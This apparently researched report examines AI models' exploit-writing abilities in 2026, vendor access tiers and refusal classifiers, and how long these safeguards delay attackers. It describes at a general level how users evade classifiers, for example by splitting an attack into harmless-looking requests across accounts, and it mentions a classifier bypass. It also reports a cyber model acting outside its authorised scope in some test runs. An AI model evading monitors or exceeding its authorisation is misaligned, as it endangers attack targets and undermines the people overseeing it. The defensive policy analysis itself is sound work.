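# Restricted access and usage friction as safeguards against AI-assisted exploit development, and how much delay they buy

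## What is AI-assisted exploit development, and what would it mean to delay it?

AI-assisted exploit development is the use of AI models to turn flaws in software into working attacks. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do something it should not. An exploit is the code or procedure that turns the vulnerability into an attack, for example by running the attacker's commands on someone else's computer. Only a small number of specialists used to write exploits for well-defended software, and they often needed weeks for each one. In 2026, AI models became able to do much of this work unaided, and the companies that build them began to treat the ability as dangerous.

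Those companies now rely on two kinds of safeguard. Access gating means giving a model, or its less restricted version, only to users the developer has selected or verified. Usage friction covers whatever makes misuse slower, more expensive or riskier for everyone else, such as refusals, filters and identity checks. Because rival developers train similar models, and some publish theirs for anyone to download, these safeguards mostly delay misuse rather than prevent it. The length of the delay depends on the attacker and the task.

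### From flaw to attack

Exploit development begins with finding a vulnerability. A researcher may read the source code, or feed the program millions of malformed inputs and watch for crashes. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so no patch exists. An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public but that many users have not yet patched.

Attackers who use n-days can skip most of the search for a flaw because the patch shows where it was, as Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, a study from the AI developer Anthropic. An attacker compares the old version of the program with the new one, sees which lines changed, and works backwards to the mistake that the change corrects. Each machine remains open to attack until it installs the update, and security people call this interval the patch gap.

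The next step is to show that an attacker can reach the flaw. A proof of concept is an input that triggers the flaw on demand, usually crashing the program. A crash alone does not give the attacker control. To gain control, the exploit writer has to build primitives, which are small, dependable capabilities such as reading or writing memory at a chosen address, and combine them until the program runs code the attacker has chosen. Address randomisation makes this harder by hiding where things sit in memory, and a sandbox confines a program so that a takeover of one part does not spread to the rest.

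Turning a crash into a working exploit can take many steps, as one documented run shows. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities, describes an attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to exploit V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model started with a five-line script that crashed a developers' test build but produced only a harmless error message on the ordinary version. GPT-5.4 worked out which kind of object caused the fault and got V8 to treat something that was not text as text, which let it read a little memory beyond the proper boundary. It then learned where other objects were in memory, forged an object that let it read any address, and finally diverted a routine function call so that V8 launched a program of the model's choosing. The testers had switched off several standard defences, and when they switched these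 back on, GPT-5.4 no longer succeeded.

A working exploit may still be too unreliable to be worth using. A failed attempt may crash the target and alert its owner, and an attacker may get only one try. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, also from Anthropic, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) note that stability therefore matters a great deal in exploits that people buy and sell. They describe a V8 flaw from 2023 for which the public exploits worked only some of the time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, using an approach that two human experts had discussed privately and dropped as too complicated.

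A single flaw is often not enough for an attacker, so the exploit writer has to chain several. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, gives an example from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. Mythos Preview combined several kernel flaws to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine.

Xiao and colleagues note that an attacker with a working exploit still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and evade detection, all of which take time and resources. They argue that exploit writing was the step with the greatest shortage of skilled people, so it is the step a capable model changes most.

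### Where models help, and why defenders want the same help

Models now contribute at every stage of exploit development, though unevenly. The benchmark ExploitBench measures their progress on 41 V8 vulnerabilities through 16 checkpoints, from reaching the flaw to running arbitrary code. Cheng and colleagues report that every model they tested could trigger the bugs, but only models from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards obtained any useful primitives from them. Only Mythos Preview could reliably escape the V8 sandbox. It achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities, and the only other model to do so succeeded on two, with specially built software around it.

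Xiao and colleagues measured the time and cost of the same stages in their n-day experiments. They gave models 18 security patches for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview produced a working crash for 14 of them and a full exploit for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. They then tried 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code is secret, so the model had to work from the compiled program. Mythos Preview used 18 of the flaws to crash the system, the first after 31 minutes. For eight, it built a complete chain from a low-privilege account to full control, at an average of about $2,000 each. By comparison, the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft issued the relevant patch.

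The Firefox test was easier than a real attack because the models worked against the JavaScript engine alone, without the further barriers of a full browser. Neither test included the delivery and concealment that a campaign needs.

Defenders have good reason to want this ability. A company that receives a crash report has to decide whether to interrupt its customers with an urgent update, and a working exploit is a better basis for that decision than an opinion. Of the 21 Windows flaws, Microsoft had rated 14 as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and used one to take full control of the machine. Wang and colleagues say defenders can use exploit writing to judge severity, prioritise patches and test defences. For attackers, they say, the same skill cuts costs and widens the range of possible targets, and a skilled attacker can finish an exploit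 that a model has left incomplete.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), before any of these results, that defensive and offensive work often draw on the same knowledge and techniques. A security tester and a criminal might type the same request about the same program and need the same answer. They differ in whether they have permission to attack the target and in what they do with the result, but the text a model receives may include neither fact. A developer that wants to help the tester and hinder the criminal therefore has to know something about the person making the request.

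### How capable the models are

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it to a limited group of organisations that build or maintain important software. The company said the model had found thousands of severe zero-days, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Developers have reasons to advertise their own models, so outside tests carry particular weight. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Mythos Preview on a simulated company network and told it to take over the network. The exercise, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI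 cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version finished the exercise in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done.

These networks had no defenders watching them and little defensive software, the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, and the attacker started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Later models have gone further on the same exercise. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Small differences mean little with ten attempts per model, but the improvement is clear enough.

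*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index to test whether Mythos Preview was a sudden jump or a continuation of the existing trend. It places the model about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit writing, so the finding applies mainly to that. Epoch AI was much less sure about the discovery of flaws. Reports of severe vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations rose steeply in April and May, but so did spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability, which was of low severity.

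In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected that Anthropic had shown the model's successes without saying how often it reported flaws that did not exist. If a tool raises thousands of false alarms, experts still have to separate them from the real flaws. Epoch AI's later review eases that worry somewhat, since partners such as Cloudflare reported few false alarms. A model that can write exploits can also test whether a flaw is real by trying to exploit it.

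OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model reaches the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines a model at that level as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find zero-days in a wide range of well-defended systems and devise new attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. Irregular, a testing company, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra had an average success rate of 59% on a set of long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with extra training for security work, which it offers only to approved customers. OpenAI's researchers used it to write working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Earlier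 models had already searched the Firefox code, so the 81 new flaws suggest that AI has also become better at finding vulnerabilities.

ExploitGym has the longest series of scores for exploit writing. It gives a model a known vulnerability and an input that triggers it, and the model must use them to get unauthorised code execution on a remote machine. The scores below come from the ExploitGym paper, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* and Help Net Security's November report.

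| Model | ExploitGym score | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 of 898 (17.5%) | Wang and colleagues, May |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 of 898 (13.4%) | Wang and colleagues, May |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.95% | Neowin, June |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | Neowin, June |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | noze |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 32.1% | Help Net Security, November |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | Help Net Security, November |

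The scores in these rows are not all comparable. GPT-5.5 has two scores, one nearly double the other, and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored lower than the older GPT-5.5-Cyber. Time limits, instructions or the software around the model probably differed. Comparisons within a single announcement are safest, and in the announcement of GPT-6 Cyber, that model solved about one and a half times as many tasks as its predecessor. Its 48.5% may also be closer to the maximum possible score than it looks. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70% of the vulnerabilities allow code execution at all, so if OpenAI ran the full set, GPT-6 Cyber exploited at least two thirds of those that do.

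Real targets are harder than those in the May tests, which ran with the standard defences switched off. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful cases with defences on, Mythos Preview still succeeded in 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 in 21 of its 120.

### Who the attackers are

A safeguard affects very different people. At one end is the marginal attacker, whose ability or willingness to attack depends on easy access to a capable model. This attacker may be a petty criminal with no training, or a curious person who would give up after an obstacle or two. Strong models matter most to people in this group because they supply the skill they lack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes engineers at Anthropic without security training who asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

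Organised criminals have money and some expertise, and they can buy what they lack. They have to make a profit, so the price of an exploit affects which victims are worth attacking. At $2,000 for a Windows exploit chain, a target that would never have covered the cost of weeks of an expert's time may become worth attacking.

State agencies employ their own exploit writers and can wait, so restricting a model may deny them nothing if they need a single exploit against a familiar system. This is less clear if they want hundreds of exploits at once, which few teams of people could produce. Experts may also benefit from a model when attacking unusual software, such as medical devices and industrial control systems. Schneier and Lie expect models to be weakest on such software, but think that an attacker who already knows the system could make up for the weakness and gain a great deal from the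 model's reasoning.

States and organised groups count as determined attackers because they have the skill, money and motive to look for another route when one is blocked. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) identifies them as the main targets of policy on offensive AI. It accepts that restrictions delay attackers, but points out that these groups can build their own harness, the software that gives a model tools and memory, and that a good harness can make up for part of the difference between models.

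### What counts as delay

The delay from a safeguard is the time between when a particular attacker could do a particular task without the safeguard and when the same attacker can do it with the safeguard in place. The interval between a model's announcement and its general release is a poor measure of this delay, because the attacker may find another way to do the task long before the release, or may have been able to do it all along.

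Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns the idea into a small model. Each attacker has several routes to an adequate substitute, meaning another model or method that does the specific task well enough. The routes include theft, an account bought through a middleman, a rival's release and the attacker's own development work. The attacker's waiting time T is the shortest of the waits:

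T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Suppose each route has a constant chance of opening per unit of time, its rate λ, and the routes are independent. The rates add up, so the expected wait for the first route to open is 1/(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ). An attacker with three routes that would each take a year on average waits an average of four months for the first to open. A marginal attacker may have no route beyond the public product, in which case the combined rate is close to zero and the delay lasts about as long as the restriction does.

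The independence assumption is strong, because one leaked model could open several routes at once. Commey's baseline delay of a little over a year for sophisticated attackers is illustrative rather than measured. The structure is still useful because it explains how the same policy can delay an amateur by a year and a state by a few weeks or not at all. It also makes the delay depend on the task, since a substitute that finds flaws well may be useless for breaking into a defended network.

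The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. Suppose an attacker with unrestricted use of a strong model would have an exploit for a Windows n-day the day after the patch appears, and a safeguard delays this by two weeks, to day 15. Microsoft's Autopatch service, which Xiao and colleagues use as an example of fairly quick updating, takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices and forces a restart on day 11. Most of those devices would therefore no longer have the flaw by day 15, but a hospital scanner that is updated once a year would be as exposed as before.

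A two-week delay can also be slightly too short. For the Firefox patches in the study, the corrected code was public for a median of 19 days before users received the new version. At that median, an attacker who starts when the code appears and is delayed by two weeks still has five days before users receive the fix.

Now take a zero-day that nobody has found. No patch is on its way, so the software on day 15 is the same as on day 1, and the delay helps only if a defender happens to find and fix the flaw in between. Commey gives a formula for this kind of race. If defenders put protection in place at rate μ, attackers obtain a substitute at rate λ, and the protected period lasts for a time τ, then the chance that a given defender finishes first is

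μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders need two years on average, attackers need three months, and the protected period lasts one year, the chance is about 11%. Extending the period indefinitely would barely raise it, because the attackers' speed sets the limit.

The Windows example also assumes that the attacker loses two weeks on that particular exploit. A safeguard that forces an attacker to go back to writing exploits by hand causes that delay with every patch, giving users a chance to update each time. But an attacker who gets around the safeguard after two weeks is delayed only once, and can then start on each new patch the day it appears.

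## Who may use the strongest models, and how are they checked?

Anthropic and OpenAI sell general models that block much exploit work, and give less restricted versions to people and organisations that pass a check. Both companies ask for evidence about the user because they cannot tell the user's purpose from a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code", the example in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

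### How an application works

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants that the company updated in October 2026, gives the clearest account of the procedure. Applicants first choose whether to apply as an individual or for an organisation. Individuals need a physical, government-issued identity document, and Anthropic may ask them for a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number, and only an owner or administrator of the account can submit the form. All applicants describe their security work and how they will use the model.

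The further evidence depends on the tier. Defense Access, the lowest, covers investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in two days. Red Team Access adds exploit development and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points). Only organisations can apply, and they must show that they already do this work. An established testing firm can offer a recognised accreditation or credit for a recently published vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted report.

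Many large companies have a red team of staff who attack the company's systems to test them. Such a team has to name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry entry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Applicants also have to protect their accounts, because anyone who stole a login would have the same access as its owner. For Defense Access, an organisation attests that its users log in with two-factor authentication and that it replaces its API keys (the codes that let software call the model) at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, it also attests to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections.

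By default, approval covers only work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent hunting for bugs under the programme's rules. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval for each service. If its staff run the model on a client's behalf, the client may receive only finished work that those staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers type requests to the model. In every tier, it still forbids extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service until it stops working.

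Anthropic logs how participants use the model to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

### Anthropic: from 12 organisations to three tiers

Anthropic began with a much smaller group and no such tiers. When it launched Project Glasswing in April, it named 12 organisations: itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received Mythos Preview. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the work and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

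Under the original Cyber Verification Program, vetted security teams outside this group faced fewer blocks on Claude Opus and Sonnet. The program did not include Mythos, which is more capable at this work.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), many worked in fields that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare, and many were suppliers whose code other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

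A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the general public. Its safeguards passed some high-risk security requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Members of the restricted programme could move up to Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. From then on, the company restricted access to the version with fewer safeguards.

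Anthropic merged its two programmes on October 6. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the three current tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1. In a test of multi-stage attacks reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the safeguards interrupted 46 of 50 attempts under the Defense Access tier and none under the Red Team Access tier.

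Specialized Access, the highest tier, is for organisations with authority to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Every applicant, even one that runs a power grid, has to explain what it cannot do under Red Team Access, and Anthropic reviews each case with the US government. Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for the models they already used. Anthropic had picked many of them because much other software depends on theirs, so organisations have entered the most permissive tier on different grounds.

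### OpenAI: from identity checks to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber for both individuals and organisations in February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals who verified their identity through an automated check met fewer obstacles in security work. Teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

In April OpenAI widened the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tier, a version trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. A source told Axios that government agencies went through the same vetting as commercial customers (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026). OpenAI also gave the model to the US and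 UK governments' AI testing institutes to evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

By May there were three levels of access, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples of how they differed. A user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers other help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. The user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refuses, while the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the attack and tests it on a local copy.

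In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI normally screens requests to its models with classifiers, separate programs that block requests that look dangerous, and also trains the models themselves to refuse such requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removed the screening from GPT-5.6 Sol but left its trained refusals in place. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less. On the company's own set of advanced requests, Sol with Blue access completed 2% and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%.

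When GPT-6 Astra followed in September, selected Daybreak organisations received it some days before paying customers in general. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the model's most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Blue users can still use Astra only with its standard safeguards. To get fewer refusals, they have to use GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna instead, according to OpenAI's current help page. A defender can therefore pass the company's identity check and still be unable to use its best general model for much exploit work.

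GPT-6 Cyber has the strictest conditions. A customer needs Red access and then separate approval for the model. By default, requests must come from approved networks, so a stolen password is of little use on other networks. OpenAI also monitors whether the model does only what the user has permission to do, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

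Individuals in Daybreak must also log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device whose secret code nobody can copy to another machine. Existing users had until October 1 to set one up. A user who removes the key can lose access and then has to repeat the identity check, with no guarantee of approval.

The table sets the current tiers side by side, using the help pages of Anthropic and OpenAI and the announcements above.

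| Access | Who can apply | What it opens up | Main checks and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity or business check; no default limit on users |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Exploit development, authorised penetration testing | Proof of testing work; background checks; up to 75 users |
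| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations with authority to test critical systems | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | Review with the US government; managed devices; up to 25 users |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Identity or organisation check; hardware key for individuals |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations, with separate approval | Fewer refusals on Astra; GPT-5.6 Cyber | Legal attestations; monitoring; authorised work only |
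| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers | OpenAI's strongest model for exploit work | Approval for the model; approved networks; checks of actions against authorisation |

Both companies also let approved firms pass on some of the benefit to their customers. Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and others can build OpenAI's models into their own security products and services. Their customers do not automatically get direct access to the models, according to it-daily's article *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*.

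### How widely to share a capability

Policy researchers use the term "differential access" for when a developer controls who can use a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Refusing everyone would not achieve this, because some attackers will find a substitute anyway, and defenders would face them without comparable tools. Researchers call this danger an "offensive overhang".

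For a weak model, the sensible policy is to promote access by letting anyone use it and encouraging defenders to adopt it. Attackers gain little, and many small security firms can experiment. For a stronger model, the developer can manage access by giving different users different levels, which takes more administration and may slow down honest users. Denying access by default suits a model that would give a poorly funded criminal the abilities of a state, though the developer still looks for a few defenders who can use it safely.

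To choose between these policies, a developer first measures what the model can do. An AISI scale runs from no cyber skill at level 0 to the skill of a well-resourced state at level 6. A model's level should be set by its best area, so one that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another counts as a 5. The developer then rates possible users by how much depends on them and by how well they could use and protect the model. In general, the more capable the model, the better prepared a user has to be.

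Microsoft and Apple score high on both counts. A water utility may be just as important to the people it serves but have nobody on its staff who could run the model or guard the login. Independent researchers are often the reverse: few people depend on them directly, but they have the skill to find flaws in software that millions use. A single entry test would serve these groups badly, which is why researchers have proposed a different arrangement for each:

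- Companies that make security products for utilities get early access and financial help, so that the utilities can buy something ready-made.
- Independent researchers verify their identity and can then request exploits that a filter blocks for everyone else.
- A small group of major software makers uses a strong model to find flaws in products before release.
- For the most dangerous models, the developer or a government runs the attack tests itself and hands over the findings. The organisation being tested never touches the model.

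Glasswing initially closely resembled the arrangement for major software makers, and Defense Access and Daybreak Blue resemble the one for researchers. Utilities came later, in October, when Anthropic (2026) announced a programme that sends engineers, its models and its threat research to defenders of power, water and transport systems. Anthropic also began offering free security scans to open-source projects, whose maintainers can benefit without running a strong model.

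Managed access depends on monitoring users, but an honest security team's prompts may describe holes in its own network or contain a client's secrets, which it should not leave on another company's servers. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the records of their use in cloud storage they control. OpenAI lets customers arrange for it to retain no data, but those who do so with GPT-6 Cyber must set up a separate system called Private Safety Processing. Developers also compete for these customers, so each has a commercial reason to monitor less than its rivals do.

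### What identity proves about intent

An identity check ties an account to someone the developer can ban and the police can find. That should discourage a person who is merely curious or who wants to misuse the model under their own name. Evidence of past work adds a little more deterrence, since an accredited firm has a reputation to lose. Neither check shows what the user will do with the next exploit, because a professional tester has the same skills as a criminal, and someone with an honest record may still take a bribe or act on a grudge.

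Verifying a user's identity also does not show that they have permission to attack a particular target. That permission comes from the system's owner, and the model's developer is usually not involved. In OpenAI's React example, the user who wanted to attack the live website gave only its address, and nothing in the request showed who owned the site. The two versions of the model responded differently because the accounts had different levels of access. OpenAI acknowledged that broader access would require more confidence about who users are, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

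Anthropic tries to close part of this gap by having red teams confirm that each test has approval, but the confirmation comes from the applicant. The checks on GPT-6 Cyber's behaviour go further because they continue while the model is working. They can catch a user who starts work on a system outside the agreed scope, if OpenAI has an accurate record of that scope.

These checks also help when an honest user's model acts outside its permitted bounds, which vetting the user does not prevent. GPT-5.6 Cyber did so in 5.51% of graded test runs without added safety instructions, and GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%, according to International Business Times Australia.

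The checks also exclude people with honest purposes. An independent exploit researcher cannot get Red Team Access from Anthropic, however long their record, while a small firm with two certified testers can. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions and to anyone under 18. OpenAI also removed access from some Daybreak Blue accounts after finding a technical fault in its verification process, then apologised and told the users to apply again.

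These requirements probably keep a marginal attacker, who has no professional record or registered company, out of the higher tiers, though a borrowed or stolen account may still get around them. An organised group that founded a testing company today would have to wait a year to meet the rule about year-old registrations, but it could avoid that wait by using an older company or earning credit for a published vulnerability. Meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval, and the group would still be monitored once it had access. The checks raise its costs and create a trail that investigators could follow.

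### Who decides who may defend themselves

A week after Anthropic launched Glasswing, OpenAI objected to this way of choosing users, saying it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred clear criteria and identity checks that it could increasingly automate, so that small organisations could qualify on the same terms as large ones. In an action plan published the same month, it argued that criminals would adopt whatever tools were available, and that the best response was to equip trusted defenders "at every level" faster than their adversaries could adapt.

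Anthropic argued for starting small because a general release would need safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. It wrote in June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had such safeguards. With access limited to a few organisations, it made sense to begin with those whose code reached the most people, since a fix in a widely used operating system also protects users outside the programme. The company also said that the slowest part of security work was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws, which weakens the case for having thousands more people look for them at once.

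This approach is weak because a repaired browser does not help a hospital with a flaw in its own custom software. Anthropic accepted that the first group was far too small for the long run. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the strongest tools, and it thought other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Starting small was defensible only if access widened quickly, but the three-tier programme came six months after Glasswing, when much of that 6 to 12 months had passed.

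The two companies' access policies have since become more similar. Anthropic now accepts individuals and publishes detailed criteria. OpenAI reserves its strongest cyber model for customers it selects. Although it promised clear, objective criteria, its support staff cannot reverse a rejection or explain the checks behind it.

Private selection also gives the developers considerable commercial power. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and described Anthropic and OpenAI as the industry's new kingmakers. It pointed out that selective access lets the two companies limit dangerous capabilities while earning money from them. A security firm with the best model may build products that its rivals cannot match. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell their own security tools, so some of the applicants they judge are their competitors.

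An outside body could reduce that conflict of interest. Anthropic suggested at the launch of Glasswing that an independent organisation, with members from business and government, might eventually take over this kind of work. So far the main outside influence has been the US government. It takes part in every review for Specialized Access, including those of foreign applicants, and it once used an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its involvement makes the companies less free to favour their own customers, but may not reassure a power company in a country that has poor relations with the United States.

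Some security researchers say that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse equipped than attackers who use publicly downloadable open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays this criticism from TechCrunch. OpenAI has put $1 billion into subsidised access for government agencies and essential services with little money, which does not help researchers who can pay but remain in the lower tier.

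## How do refusals and other friction work for everyone else, and what do they cost?

Most users have never applied for verified access, so the developer has to judge them mainly by what they type. Anthropic and OpenAI put several checks between these users and a working exploit. Every check makes mistakes, and many of them affect defenders, because legitimate security work looks so much like an attack.

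### One request, several checks

If someone without verified access asks GPT-5.6 Sol to search a browser for flaws and combine them into a working attack, the first obstacle is the model's training. OpenAI trains its models on allowed and forbidden requests until they routinely refuse the forbidden ones. It also trains them on simulated multi-step tasks so that they learn to avoid harmful actions as well as harmful answers.

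Separate programs also check the conversation, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A fast classifier flags messages about cybersecurity. A slower model trained on OpenAI's rules then identifies the kind of activity involved and blocks the answer if the risk is too high. For some high-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the numerical activity inside the model as it writes. When that activity resembles the patterns that come before harmful text, the system stops sending text to the user until another check determines whether it is harmful.

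A patient user might split the attack into small requests that each look harmless, and spread them over several sessions or accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes this among its threats, and the company's systems therefore also look for patterns across conversations. Repeated requests for chained exploits or large-scale vulnerability searches may trigger a deeper automated review of the account, and sometimes a person examines it. OpenAI can then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, tell the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. Astra also has a stricter setting for accounts that look risky, in which it refuses most dual-use requests, meaning those that could serve either defence or attack.

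Anthropic's checks are broadly similar, but it reroutes requests blocked on Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8. The user gets a notice when this happens, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked request on a weaker model. Someone with a harmless question therefore often gets some help, while an attacker gets at most what a weaker model with its own safeguards will provide.

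These checks can be very effective when nobody tries to evade them. In an internal Anthropic test reported by The Hacker News (2026), the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive tasks. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5.6 recognised 80.6% of the dangerous cybersecurity material in a test set the company deliberately made difficult. The figure for biology was 94.8%.

A monitor that misses one dangerous request in five can still stop an attack, because serious exploit work takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges. If the misses were independent, three dangerous requests in a row would get through less than 1% of the time. In practice they aren't independent, because a wording that works once will often work again. OpenAI therefore worries most about bypasses that work on many different requests, and less about those that take new effort each time.

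### What stays blocked and what verification unlocks

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The table shows how it applied them to Fable 5 after relaunching the model in July.

| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, hiding from antivirus software, sabotage of power or water systems | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Blocked |
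| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Many requests allowed, but a large fraction blocked |
| Benign use | Secure coding, patching, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Meant to be allowed |

Anthropic knowingly blocks many requests in the low-risk category that it does not consider dangerous. No classifier can separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, and blocking more broadly lets fewer harmful ones through. The company calls these blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon researchers found a bypass in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that was meant to stop it but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

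Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. A type of vulnerability now in the high-risk category would therefore move to the low-risk one as soon as a competitor's public model could find it.

Verification removes some of these blocks. In July, approved users of the Opus and Sonnet models could get help with dual-use work such as exploit development, but not with ransomware or mass data theft, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. Anthropic has since relaxed its limits for the users it has checked most thoroughly. Red Team Access covers building offensive tools and imitating real attackers, which can involve techniques on the July list of prohibited uses.

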